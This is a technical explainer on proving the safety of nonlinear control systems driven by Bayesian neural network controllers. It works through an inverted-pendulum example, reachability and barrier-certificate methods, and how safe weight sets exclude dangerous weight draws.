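# Safety verification of nonlinear control systems with Bayesian neural network controllers

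## What is a Bayesian neural network controller, and what does it mean for it to be safe?

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights are random variables rather than fixed numbers. Each draw of the weights gives an ordinary network, and different draws give networks that behave somewhat differently. A BNN controller uses such a network to control a physical system, which control engineers call the plant. It takes the plant's current condition as input and outputs an action, such as a motor torque or a steering angle. Because the weights vary, the same condition can produce different actions, and a proof that the plant stays clear of danger must account for all of them.

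Safety verification means proving mathematically, rather than by test runs, that a dangerous condition cannot arise. Researchers have studied this extensively for ordinary neural network controllers but much less for Bayesian ones. Two papers address the Bayesian case for unlimited running time. *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) posed the problem for systems that advance in discrete steps. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers* (Zeng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) extended it to systems that move continuously.

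### The plant and the controller

Both papers use the inverted pendulum as a test problem. It is a rod on a hinge that falls over unless a motor keeps correcting it. Its state, the list of numbers that describes the plant at one moment, consists of the angle θ from upright, in radians, and the angular velocity v. The control action u is the torque, which the motor limits to the range [−1, 1].

In discrete time the dynamics are a rule x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) that turns the current state and action into the next state. One step of the pendulum lasts 0.05 seconds. With the constants that Lechner and colleagues chose, and for angles within a quarter turn of upright, the rule comes to:

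v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.05 · (9.37 θ(t) + 9.38 u(t))

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + 0.05 · v(t+1)

The term in θ is gravity, which pulls harder the further the rod leans. True gravity follows the sine of the angle; Lechner and colleagues replaced the sine with straight-line pieces so that an exact solver could handle it. (Their printed formula leaves the factor 0.05 off the gravity term. This is almost certainly a slip, since a rod leaning at 30 degrees would then gain a speed of 4.9 in one step, against at most 0.47 from the motor.)

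In continuous time, the dynamics give the state's rate of change as dx/dt = f(x, u). For the same pendulum with the sine restored, dθ/dt = v and dv/dt = 14.7 sin θ + 9.38 u. Zeng and colleagues use this form and require both the dynamics and the controller to be locally Lipschitz, which means that within any small region, the change in output is at most a constant times the change in input. This ensures that each starting state leads to exactly one path.

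A controller is a function u = π(x) from states to actions. A very small neural network that does the job has two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2θ + 0.5v)

h₂ = max(0, −2θ − 0.5v)

u = −h₁ + h₂

The function max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, and the numbers 2, 0.5, −1 and so on are the weights. In larger networks, each layer computes max(0, Wx + b), where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets, and passes the result on. The pendulum controllers of Lechner and colleagues have 16 hidden units. When the rod is at rest at θ = 0.3, the two-unit network gives h₁ = 0.6, h₂ = 0 and u = −0.6. The velocity after one step is −0.14, so the rod has begun to swing back.

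Feeding the action into the plant and the new state back into the controller closes the loop. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) writes the closed-loop system as a single map, x(t+1) = f(x(t), π(x(t))), with no free input. Safety is a property of this combined map, not of the network alone. A controller that always pushes against the rod's lean would pass a check of the network in isolation, but the rod could still fall because the push was too weak. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of automated drug dosing, explains that tools that check a network in isolation cannot establish that the closed loop stays safe over time. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) also observes this and adds that the action responsible for a violation may occur several steps before it.

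### Safety as a statement about trajectories

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that the closed loop goes through. To define safety, an engineer specifies two sets of states. The initial set contains every state in which a run may begin. For the pendulum, these are the states with |θ| ≤ π/6 (30 degrees) and |v| ≤ 0.2. The unsafe set contains the states to avoid, which for the pendulum are those with |θ| ≥ 0.9 (about 52 degrees) or |v| ≥ 2. The system is safe if no trajectory that starts in the initial set ever enters the unsafe set.

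This requirement covers infinitely many starting states, so no number of successful test runs can establish it. It does not cover performance, so a pendulum that wobbles at 40 degrees forever is safe. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) also requires every trajectory to reach a goal set.

The meaning of "ever" depends on the time horizon. Akinwande and colleagues guarantee safety only for a fixed, finite number of steps T; for the pendulum, T = 200 would cover ten seconds. Both Bayesian papers aim for a guarantee over an unbounded horizon, which covers all future time.

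Zeng and colleagues define safety relative to a domain, a region of states within which their analysis applies. A trajectory violates safety only if it reaches the unsafe set without first leaving the domain, so a trajectory that leaves the domain and then reaches the unsafe set does not contradict their guarantee. The strength of the guarantee therefore depends on the choice of domain, or on a separate argument that the system cannot leave it.

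### From fixed weights to a spread of actions

Now suppose that the weights of the two-unit network are uncertain. Let the weight from θ to h₁ follow a Gaussian distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, and let the weight from h₁ to u follow one with mean −1 and standard deviation 0.3. The rod again stands still at θ = 0.3, where h₂ is zero and plays no part. Three draws give three different controllers:

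| Draw | Weight from θ to h₁ | Weight from h₁ to u | Action u | Velocity after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | −0.9 | −0.57 | −0.13 |
| B | 1.4 | −0.5 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| C | 2.5 | −1.3 | −0.98 | −0.32 |

At this angle the motor needs a torque of about −0.30 to hold the rod still. Draws A and C return the rod towards upright, but under draw B it keeps falling slowly. One such step does no harm, but the table cannot show whether a long run of them can, because that depends on the closed loop. Over many draws the action has a mean of −0.6 and a standard deviation of about 0.24.

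### Learning the distribution

In practice nobody picks these Gaussians by hand. Training starts from a prior p(w), a distribution over the weight vector w chosen before any data come in, usually a Gaussian centred on zero. Given a data set D, Bayes' rule produces the posterior:

p(w | D) = p(D | w) · p(w) / p(D)

The likelihood p(D | w) measures how well the network with weights w fits the data, so the posterior favours weights that fit well and that the prior did not rule out. The denominator is the average of the likelihood over all possible weight vectors. Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a neural network, so every BNN in use relies on an approximation.

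Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(w) and adjusts q until it is as close as possible. The usual choice is what Zhou, Kyrki and colleagues (2025), in *Combining Bayesian Inference and Reinforcement Learning for Agent Decision Making*, describe as the mean-field family, in which every variable has its own independent factor. With Gaussian factors, training has to find a mean and a variance for each weight, twice as many numbers as for an ordinary network. It does so by minimising

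KL(q ‖ p(w)) − E_q[log p(D | w)]

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q has moved from the prior, and the second term rewards fit to the data, averaged over draws from q. The price of the simple shape is that q ignores any correlation between weights and, as Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out, tends to settle around a single peak of a posterior that may have many.

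Monte Carlo dropout needs even less computation. Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units at each pass. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, showed that it amounts to variational inference with an on-or-off distribution, so leaving dropout on after training yields samples from an approximate posterior. *Bayesian neural networks via MCMC* (2023) disputes this Bayesian interpretation, arguing that dropout is no substitute for sampling from the posterior itself and that the role of the prior in it is questionable.

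Hamiltonian Monte Carlo doesn't assume a shape for the posterior distribution over the weights. It takes a random walk through the space of weights, using equations from mechanics to explore faster. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) note in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* that the method is correct in the limit of many samples. It produces a list of weight vectors rather than a formula. It used to require too much computation for all but small networks, but Sommer and Rügamer (2026) report in *Position* that modern samplers take roughly as long as ordinary training once they have a good starting point.

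Researchers disagree about which approximation is best. Sommer and Rügamer find that sampling gives better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than variational inference, whereas in Sheinkman and Wade's experiments variational inference gave the better uncertainty estimates overall. The disagreement matters less for safety proofs. If every network with weights in a given set is safe, that remains true however the posterior was approximated, and the approximation changes only the probability of the set. Independent Gaussians are also convenient for a proof because each weight has a centre and a width.

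### What the weights are uncertain about

Researchers distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) defines model (epistemic) uncertainty as the part that shrinks with more information, and data (aleatoric) uncertainty as the part that does not, such as sensor noise. The spread of a BNN's weights represents model uncertainty. This spread should be wide where training examples were scarce and narrow where they were plentiful.

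Noise in the plant, such as a gust of wind hitting the pendulum, belongs in the dynamics and not in the controller's weights. Akinwande and colleagues therefore model it with a separate term, a disturbance that can take any value in a fixed set at each step. Neither Bayesian paper includes such a term. In both, the plant responds to a given action in exactly one way, so all the randomness comes from the weights, and random plants are left to future work.

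The meaning of the uncertainty in the controller's weights depends on how the controller was trained. For their nonlinear test problems, Zeng and colleagues train a BNN to imitate a model predictive controller. At each step, the model predictive controller uses a model of the plant to search for the sequence of actions with the lowest total cost over the next several steps, then applies the first action. They run this controller in simulation, record pairs of states and actions, and fit a BNN with 16 hidden ReLU units to these pairs by variational inference. The resulting posterior represents uncertainty about which action the model predictive controller would have chosen, but not about the physical properties of the pendulum. If the simulated rod had the wrong mass, more simulated data would narrow the posterior without correcting the error.

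Lechner and colleagues take their test problems from reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. They publish the trained networks and state the priors, but do not spell out the training algorithm. Neither verification method depends on how the network was trained, because each takes a finished BNN as its input. Zeng and colleagues reuse the networks of Lechner and colleagues for their comparison.

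### Three ways to steer with a BNN

A trained posterior must be turned into a controller that gives the plant one action at a time. The simplest option is to set every weight to its posterior mean. Zeng and colleagues also construct this network, but only as a reference point for their proof.

The controller can also draw several weight vectors, compute the action that each one gives, and apply the mean of those actions. If it always uses the same draws, the result is again a fixed function of the state, equivalent to one larger network made of the smaller ones side by side. If it makes fresh draws each time, some randomness remains, but it shrinks as the number of draws grows. Averaging actions can give a different result from averaging weights. For example, a ReLU unit whose input is zero at the mean weights outputs zero there, but its average output over many draws is positive because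 ReLU sets negative inputs to zero. In the pendulum example, both methods give −0.6.

Both options produce a deterministic controller, so methods for ordinary networks apply to them, at least in principle. The third option is to draw a weight vector and apply the action that network gives. Lechner and colleagues use the randomness to explore during reinforcement learning, and Zeng and colleagues expect the redundancy to make control more robust.

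When the weights are sampled, the starting state no longer determines the trajectory. The rod goes one way under draw B and another under draw C, and the paths can branch again if the controller draws new weights at every step rather than once per run. Lechner and colleagues count any sequence as a trajectory if the controller could produce each action in it, however improbable the action. They call the system surely safe if all of these trajectories avoid the unsafe set, which is stronger than avoiding it with, say, 99.9% probability.

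## How is a system with an ordinary neural network controller proved safe?

Even when the weights are fixed, a proof has to cover all starting states at once. One way is to compute, step by step, a region that contains every state the system could have reached. Another is to find a boundary that no trajectory can cross. If someone has already proved a simpler controller safe, showing that the network stays close to it can be enough.

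### Following a set of states forward

Reachability analysis tracks a set of states instead of a single state. A tool starts with the set of initial states and computes a set containing every action the network can output from them. It uses both sets to compute a third, containing every state the plant can reach in one step, and repeats the process from that set. If none of the sets of states overlaps the unsafe set, the system is safe for the steps computed.

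The exact reachable sets soon become too complicated to compute, so tools enclose them in simple shapes. Each shape contains the whole reachable set and possibly some states the system cannot reach. A verdict of "safe" is therefore always correct, but an overlap with the unsafe set may be a false alarm.

The simplest shape is a box, which gives each variable its own interval. Take the pendulum with the two-unit network, and suppose that θ lies between 0.2 and 0.3 and v between −0.1 and 0.1. The input to h₁, which is 2θ + 0.5v, lies between 0.35 and 0.65. The other unit outputs zero, so the action lies between −0.65 and −0.35. Multiplied out, the plant's rule for the velocity is

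v(t+1) = v(t) + 0.4685 θ(t) + 0.469 u(t)

and adding up the smallest value of each term gives −0.1 + 0.094 − 0.305 = −0.311. The largest values add up to 0.076.

No real rod reaches either extreme. The lower one combines the weak gravity of a small angle with the strong push that the network gives only at a large angle. If one first substitutes u = −2θ − 0.5v into the rule, it becomes v(t+1) = 0.7655 v(t) − 0.4695 θ(t), and the true range is −0.217 to −0.017. Every rod is already swinging back, yet the box contains rods that are still falling. The second step starts from this oversized box, so the error compounds:

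| | Velocity by interval arithmetic | Width | True velocity | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 to 0.10 | 0.20 |
| After one step | −0.31 to 0.08 | 0.39 | −0.22 to −0.02 | 0.20 |
| After two steps | −0.53 to 0.12 | 0.65 | −0.30 to −0.11 | 0.20 |

At the seventh step, 0.35 seconds into the run, the box contains speeds above 2 and so overlaps the unsafe set. The analysis therefore fails to prove safety, although every actual rod from the starting box settles upright and none moves faster than 0.5. Interval arithmetic does take little compute, and it works just as well when the weights are intervals, which makes it useful for BNNs.

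A zonotope avoids much of this error by recording where the uncertainty comes from. It is the set of points c + Gβ, where c is a centre, G is a matrix, and each entry of β ranges from −1 to 1. For the pendulum, θ = 0.25 + 0.05β₁ and v = 0.1β₂, so the action is −0.5 − 0.1β₁ − 0.05β₂. Because β₁ appears in both the gravity term and the torque, its two contributions partly cancel, and the zonotope gives exactly the true range in the table.

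This works perfectly only while everything is linear. A ReLU whose input may be positive or negative is not linear, so the tool has to bound its output between two straight lines. For an input x between l < 0 and r > 0, Li and colleagues use the lower line αx, for any α between 0 and 1, and the upper line r(x − l)/(r − l). For example, if x lies between −0.2 and 0.6, the upper line is 0.75(x + 0.2). At x = 0 this upper bound is 0.15, while the true output is 0.

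Nonlinear plant dynamics also need an enclosure. A Taylor model represents a quantity as a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the error. For example, sin θ equals θ − θ³/6 to within 0.0003 when |θ| ≤ 0.5. Taylor models can represent curved sets, but they require more computation. In continuous time, the tool must also enclose the states that the plant passes through between control actions.

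A tool can reduce the remaining error by cutting the initial set into smaller pieces and following each one, since straight lines fit a curve better over a short range. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Dividing each variable's range into ten gives 100 boxes for the pendulum and a trillion for a system with 12 variables.

Even a very tight analysis covers only the steps that the tool has computed. Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, object that the resulting guarantees last for seconds rather than minutes or hours, whereas a car's cruise control must be safe however long the trip is. The proof does cover all time if the set at some step lies entirely inside the set from an earlier step, because the system then cannot reach any state outside the sets already computed.

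### Proofs that cover all time

A set is a positive invariant if, whenever the state x is in the set, the next state f(x, π(x)) is in it too. If such a set contains every initial state and no unsafe state, then every run starts in the set and stays there, so no run ever becomes unsafe. Proving that a set is invariant requires checking only one step from each state in it, so no error builds up over time.

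The hard part is finding an invariant set. The whole region outside the unsafe set is rarely invariant. For example, a pendulum at θ = 0.89 falling outward at a speed of 1.9 is not yet unsafe, but even at full torque its angle will reach an unsafe 0.98 one step later. An invariant set must exclude every state that leads to an unsafe one, so its shape depends on both the plant and the controller.

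In continuous time there is no next step to examine. Since trajectories are continuous, though, the state can leave a set only through its boundary, so it is enough to know which way the system moves there. A barrier certificate puts this into the form of a function B of the state. Stephen Prajna, Ali Jadbabaie and George Pappas developed the method in the 2000s. In the sign convention that suits the later sections, B must satisfy three conditions:

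1. B(x) ≥ 0 for every x in the initial set.
2. B(x) < 0 for every x in the unsafe set.
3. ∇B(x) · f(x, π(x)) > 0 for every x with B(x) = 0.

The gradient ∇B points in the direction in which B increases fastest. Its dot product with the state's velocity f, called the Lie derivative, is the rate at which B changes along a trajectory. The third condition therefore requires B to be increasing whenever it is zero.

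To see why the conditions suffice, suppose that some trajectory goes from the initial set to the unsafe set. Along this trajectory, B starts at zero or above and ends below zero. Let t* be the last moment up to which B has never been negative. B is continuous, so it equals zero at t*. By the third condition, B is increasing at t*, so it is positive just afterwards. This contradicts the definition of t* as the last such moment.

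The third condition needs a strict inequality. Suppose a state moves at constant speed, dx/dt = 1, from x = −1 towards an unsafe region x ≥ 1, and let B = −x³. The first two conditions hold. B is zero at x = 0, and its rate of change there is −3x² = 0. This would satisfy the third condition if it used "≥", yet the state still reaches the unsafe region. Li and colleagues check a version that allows equality but covers more states. It requires the rate of change of B to be at least −αB wherever B ≥ 0, for some positive constant α. B then shrinks no faster than exponentially, so if it starts positive it never becomes negative.

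In a one-dimensional example of the method, the plant is dx/dt = x³ + u and the controller is u = −2x, so the closed loop is dx/dt = x³ − 2x. Runs start with |x| ≤ 0.5, and the unsafe set is 1.1 ≤ |x| ≤ 1.2. Without control, a run from x = 0.5 would enter the unsafe set after about 1.6 time units. A candidate certificate is B = 1 − x².

- On the initial set, B is at least 1 − 0.25 = 0.75.
- On the unsafe set, B is at most 1 − 1.21 = −0.21.
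- The rate of change of B is −2x(x³ − 2x) = 4x² − 2x⁴. B is zero only at x = 1 and x = −1, and there the rate is 2.

All three conditions hold, so the system is safe for all time. This proof does not require solving the differential equation or computing any trajectories. The set where B ≥ 0, which is |x| ≤ 1, is a positive invariant.

### Finding a certificate and checking it

For a system this small, guessing B is easy. For polynomial dynamics, an optimisation method called sum-of-squares programming can search for a polynomial B, but it is generally limited to polynomials. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a more general recipe in which the certificate is itself a neural network. Abate contrasts it with abstraction, an older approach that replaces the continuous state space with a finite graph and searches the graph exhaustively.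 The graph can become enormous as systems grow. Using a certificate avoids building the graph but requires finding a suitable function. The same recipe extends to random systems, where related functions bound the probability of failure.

The search usually alternates between a learner and a verifier. The learner samples states and trains B to satisfy the conditions on them, with a penalty for each violation, such as an initial state where B is negative. B could still violate the conditions between samples, so the verifier looks for a violation anywhere in the continuous region. If it finds one, the learner adds that state to the samples and resumes training. If it proves that none exists, B is a certificate. Some versions of the loop train the controller alongside B.

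Only the verifier has to be correct, so poor training wastes time but cannot produce a false proof. However, the loop may never finish, and failing to find a certificate does not show that the system is unsafe.

The ReLUs make the verifier's task difficult. Each unit is on or off, depending on the sign of its input. Once the on-off pattern of all units is fixed, the network is a linear function, and a linear program can quickly decide whether any input in a box leads to a forbidden output. But N units have up to 2ᴺ patterns, which is 65,536 for 16 units and an 82-digit number for 270.

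Solvers skip most patterns in practice, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. The problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed answer is easy to check but the problem is at least as hard as satisfiability. Here, one linear program can confirm an answer given the right pattern. Satisfiability is the standard hard problem of logic, in which the task is to decide whether the variables in a formula can be set to true or false so that every clause is true.

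A ReLU network can encode any satisfiability problem. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. For the clause "a or not b or c", the network computes s = a + (1 − b) + c and then 1 − max(0, 1 − s), which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. Two more units per variable exclude fractions, because max(0, 0.1 − x) + max(0, x − 0.9) reaches 0.1 only when x is 0 or 1. The problem has a solution exactly when some input makes every clause output 1 and every variable's extra output 0.1. A checker that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore also solve every satisfiability problem fast.

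Exact solvers are directly subject to this worst case. Some are satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which combine logical case distinctions with arithmetic. Bound propagation is faster but inexact. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li and colleagues adapt to control, starts from the quantity that must be positive and works backwards through the computation, replacing each nonlinear operation with linear bounds. The result is a linear function of the state that is a lower bound on that quantity. If the minimum of this function over a box is positive, the condition holds throughout the box. Like a zonotope, this method tracks which quantities depend on the same inputs.

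The tool typically starts by following gradients to search for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds once over the whole region. If those bounds are inconclusive, it splits the region into smaller boxes and bounds each one, processing tens of thousands in parallel on a graphics processor. It then reports "verified", "falsified" or, if time runs out, "unknown".

A tool of this kind works on boxes, but the barrier condition concerns only the states where B is zero or positive, and the outline of that region is curved and unknown. Li and colleagues therefore rewrite the condition to require that, at every state in a surrounding box, either B is negative or its rate of change is high enough. The rate of change also depends on the gradient of the network B. In *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues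 (2025) derive linear bounds on this gradient layer by layer and combine them with bounds on the plant. Where the result is inconclusive, they divide the region further.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the loop by training on sets instead of sample states. At every training step, the method uses zonotopes to enclose the values of B over the entire initial and unsafe sets. It then divides the state space into pieces, discards those where B cannot be zero, and bounds the rate of change of B on the rest. The training loss penalises the worst value that these bounds allow. A loss of zero therefore proves that the conditions hold everywhere, without a separate verification step.

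### Showing that the network stays within safe limits

In the proof for dx/dt = x³ + u, the third condition constrains the controller only at the two points where B = 0. At x = 1 it requires 1 + u < 0, so any action below −1 works, and at x = −1 any action above 1 works. A neural network could replace u = −2x without a new certificate if its actions at these two points are within these limits and it is continuous enough for trajectories to be well defined.

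Teuber and colleagues turn this idea into a general method, VerSAILLE. It starts with a control envelope, a rule that permits a range of actions in each state. For cruise control, the envelope always permits full braking, but permits other accelerations only if the distance and speed satisfy certain inequalities. An engineer uses a theorem prover to prove that the car never hits the one in front as long as each action obeys the envelope. The proof covers unlimited time and involves no neural network. The proof also provides an invariant, the set of states in which the guarantee applies.

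A program then converts the envelope into a formula that is true for a state and an action exactly when the envelope allows that action in that state. The remaining step is to prove that the formula is true for the network's action in every state in the invariant. This proof involves only the network, because the theorem prover has already accounted for the motion of the cars. If the proof succeeds, the guarantee also holds for the closed loop with the network, for all time.

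Checking the network on its own is therefore enough here, unlike in the general case. Someone must first find a suitable envelope, though, and a network that is safe for some other reason will fail the check.

The formulas usually contain products and powers, which standard network verifiers cannot handle. Teuber and colleagues approximate the curved limits with linear pieces, pass these to an existing verifier, and test each apparent violation with an exact solver. For their aircraft example, a naive conversion could produce up to 39 trillion queries, while their method produces about 19,000.

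In that example, the networks advise pilots on how to avoid a collision. There is one network for each previous advisory, and each has 270 ReLUs in six hidden layers of 45. For intruding aircraft in level flight, Teuber and colleagues proved two of the eight cases safe, in 0.28 and 0.35 hours. The other six were unsafe. In one scenario, after earlier advice to climb, the network switches to advising a descent, and the aircraft come dangerously close six seconds later. Listing every region of unsafe inputs took between 3.7 and 5.5 hours per case. The analysis leaves out the advisory "clear of conflict", so the two proofs cover only the active advisories.

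If a verified controller already exists, the network can also imitate it closely enough to be safe too. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, do this for a model predictive controller, the kind that Zeng and colleagues' BNNs also imitate. They first choose ε, the largest error that the network may make in any action, and then design the model predictive controller to respect all safety limits even if each of its actions is off by up to ε.

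To allow for this, the controller plans with extra distance from the limits. If an error in the action shifts the next state by at most L_u times that error, and the plant magnifies differences between states by at most a factor L_x per step, then after n steps the true state can differ from the planned one by at most

L_u ε (1 + L_x + L_x² + … + L_xⁿ⁻¹)

When L_x is above 1, the allowance grows quickly, much as the boxes did in the pendulum example. In a drone example with L_x = 1.05, the allowance at step 29 removes 31% of the permitted height range and 37% of the permitted speed range.

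The second half of the argument shows that the network's error really is below ε everywhere, and not only at its training points. Suppose that the network is within ε_D of the original controller at every training point. Let L_MPC and L_NN be bounds on how steeply the original controller and the network can vary. At a distance δ from a training point, the two can have drifted apart by at most (L_MPC + L_NN)δ more. The error is therefore at most ε if every state has a training point within

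δ = (ε − ε_D) / (L_MPC + L_NN)

For a chemical reactor with four state variables, Alsmeier and colleagues set ε = 0.05 and ε_D = 0.01, and the two steepness bounds are 3.15 and 3.5. This gives δ = 0.006 and requires 6.4 million training points for a network with three hidden layers of 32 units. The original controller takes an average of 20.73 milliseconds to compute an action, so computing that many one after another would take about 37 hours. The trained network takes 0.59 milliseconds per action. In 16,000 simulation steps, it broke no limits, and its largest error was 0.0009.

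The theorem is rigorous, but its application to the reactor rests partly on estimates. Alsmeier and colleagues estimated the steepness of the original controller from measurements at 10,000 points, and a steeper spot between them would invalidate the bound. They also approximated the set of admissible states on a grid. The original controller's output may jump at some states, and even a nearby training point gives no information if it lies across the jump. The theorem assumes that the set of such states has zero volume and that random disturbances make the probability of landing on one zero. Its guarantee therefore holds with probability one, which is slightly weaker than certainty.

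### What current tools can handle

Checking learned certificates has become much faster. Vertovec and colleagues compared their bounds with dReal, an SMT solver for nonlinear arithmetic, on the same certificate networks, which had two hidden layers of 64 units. The new method checked one certificate in 1.7 seconds, compared with 635 for dReal, and another in 5.8 seconds, compared with 1,820. It checked a third in 25 seconds, while dReal ran out of time. A larger network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 units, took 145 seconds. The slowest problem took 36 minutes and needed three million pieces. All the tests ran on a desktop computer with an old graphics card.

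These certificates are control barrier functions, which prove that from every state in the set, some permitted action keeps the system in the set. They show that a safe controller exists, but not that a particular trained network is safe.

Kranzlmüller and colleagues report results for 13 systems with two to nine state variables. Their method found a valid certificate from all ten random starting points on every system, with average times between 0.5 and 19 seconds. By their own figures, FOSSIL, a leading tool of the learner-verifier type, was faster on four of the 13 systems, although they describe it as consistently slower. On one system with eight variables, FOSSIL took 48 seconds against 1 for their method and succeeded in only 80% of runs. The form of the dynamics matters more to their method's running time than the number of variables. Its slowest case had just two variables but an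 exponential term in its dynamics, while the system with nine variables took 1.1 seconds.

None of the 13 systems contains a neural network controller, and the certificates have at most ten hidden units. The times therefore show how quickly one can now find a certificate, but are not evidence about large controllers. Training with verification in mind also helps. Li and colleagues report that, for a drone moving in a vertical plane, a model trained directly on the verifier's bounds was five times faster to verify than one trained in a counterexample loop.

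The main comparison of tools for finite horizons is ARCH-COMP, a friendly annual competition with a category for neural network controllers. The *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024) records speed-ups of up to tenfold over the previous year, including one on a benchmark in which a ReLU network steadies a cart on a spring by swinging a weight. In 2026, four tools competed on 12 benchmarks.

Proofs that actual neural controllers are safe for unlimited time involve smaller networks. According to Teuber and colleagues, earlier methods had not gone beyond about 30 units in comparable settings, while their own method handled 270. The Bayesian pendulum controllers have 16 hidden units, so any single network drawn from their posterior is well within the size these methods can handle.

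## Why is a Bayesian controller usually unsafe as trained, and what can be proved instead?

The pendulum's posterior contains infinitely many networks, and some of them knock the rod over.

### Why some draws are dangerous

A Gaussian distribution gives every interval a positive probability, however far the interval lies from the mean, so its support (the set of values that can occur) is unbounded. If a network's output weights are Gaussian, its actions usually have unbounded support too. Lechner and colleagues conclude that BNNs are usually "unsafe by default", because some weight draws, however rare, produce an unsafe action.

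In the two-unit pendulum network, the weight from h₁ to u has a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of 0.3. If a draw makes this weight positive, the motor pushes a rod with positive θ further over. A positive weight is at least 3.3 standard deviations above the mean and occurs in about one draw in 2,300. Suppose the rod starts at rest at 30 degrees and the controller draws new weights at every step. If the weight is positive seven times in a row, the rod's speed exceeds 2 within 0.35 seconds, and the system is unsafe. The probability of such a streak is about 3 × 10⁻²⁴, which is too small to observe in practice. But sure safety requires every possible trajectory to be safe, so the system is not surely safe.

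More training data can make unsafe draws rarer but cannot eliminate them. Under the usual assumption of Gaussian noise in the data, the likelihood is positive for every weight vector, so every weight vector possible under a Gaussian prior remains possible under the exact posterior. Variational inference with Gaussian factors also gives unbounded support, whatever the data. If the standard deviation in the example fell to 0.15, a positive weight would occur in fewer than one draw in 70 billion.

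### When the argument does not apply

The argument assumes that the draws can produce any action and that some sequence of actions drives the plant into the unsafe set. Real controllers often violate the first assumption because motors have limits. Actions are bounded in all three of Lechner and colleagues' test problems. Two clip them to [−1, 1], and the third, a collision avoidance task, permits only −1, 0 and 1.

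Bounded actions can still do harm. One of the test problems is a linear system with two state variables:

y(t+1) = y(t) + 0.2 u(t)

x(t+1) = x(t) + 0.3 y(t+1) + 0.05 u(t)

Runs may start anywhere with |x| and |y| up to 0.6, and the system is unsafe once either reaches 1.2. From x = y = 0.6, two full pushes of u = 1 bring x to 1.24. The pendulum becomes unsafe after three full outward pushes from rest at 30 degrees. Clipping the controller's actions guarantees safety only if no sequence of permitted actions can make the plant unsafe. This holds for x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + u(t) with |u| ≤ 0.4, because if |x| is at most 0.9, the next |x| is at most 0.45 + 0.4 = 0.85, whatever the network does.

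The weight distribution may also be bounded. Monte Carlo dropout on 16 hidden units can produce at most 65,536 different networks, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo produces a finite list. Even computer-generated "Gaussian" samples are bounded. The common Box–Muller method, fed with 53-bit random numbers, never returns a value more than about 8.6 standard deviations from the mean. In these cases the unbounded-support argument cannot establish whether the controller is safe or unsafe. The set of possible networks may still contain dangerous ones, as it does for the pendulum, where 3.3 standard deviations are enough to reach one.

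Finally, a BNN controller may choose its action deterministically, which makes it easier to analyse but not necessarily safer. Michelmore, Wicker and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Statistical Guarantees in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control*, divide steering angles into narrow bins and apply the bin to which the BNN assigns the highest probability, so a given camera image always leads to the same action. They also point out that applying the mean action instead can be dangerous, because if the BNN gives equal probability to swerving left and right around an obstacle, the mean steers the car straight into it.

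### Keeping only the safe draws

If rare weight draws make the controller unsafe, it can discard them. Lechner and colleagues build a box around the posterior means, in which each weight lies between μᵢ − ε and μᵢ + ε. The box is a safe weight set if the closed loop is safe whenever all the weights used come from it. The controller still draws from the posterior, but discards any weight vector outside the box and draws again. This rejection sampling leaves the relative probabilities of the remaining vectors unchanged. The original BNN is surely safe if the box is still a safe weight set when ε is infinite.

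The proof therefore covers a modified controller, not the trained one. How much the two differ depends on the posterior mass of the box, which is the probability that weights drawn from the posterior fall inside it. The modified controller's actions are still random, so a learning system can still explore. Lechner and colleagues sketch a training loop that finds a safe box around the current mean weights and collects experience using only weights drawn from that box. The loop then updates the means and moves them back into the box if they have left it.

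Researchers have since used the same idea for ordinary networks that must change after deployment. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) computes a connected region of weight space in which every network meets a specification, such as a minimum accuracy on an earlier task. It replaces any update that leaves the region with the nearest point inside. *SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applies this to reinforcement learning and traces the idea of certifying regions of weight space to work on BNNs. It starts from a list of actions that could lead to an unsafe state in the next step, finds a weight box in which every network avoids those actions, and clips each weight to its interval in the box after every update.

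Such a list covers only the next step. The guarantee extends to whole runs only if every permitted action leads to a state that again has a permitted action. The pendulum in the earlier example, falling outward at θ = 0.89, has no permitted action, so a one-step list would not protect it. A safe weight set in Lechner and colleagues' sense has to account for all later steps.

### Two ways to state the problem

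The definition of a safe weight set must also specify how the weights may change during a run. In Lechner and colleagues' formulation, the controller uses a new weight vector at every time step. They ask whether the system is safe for every sequence of weight vectors w₀, w₁, w₂, … from the box.

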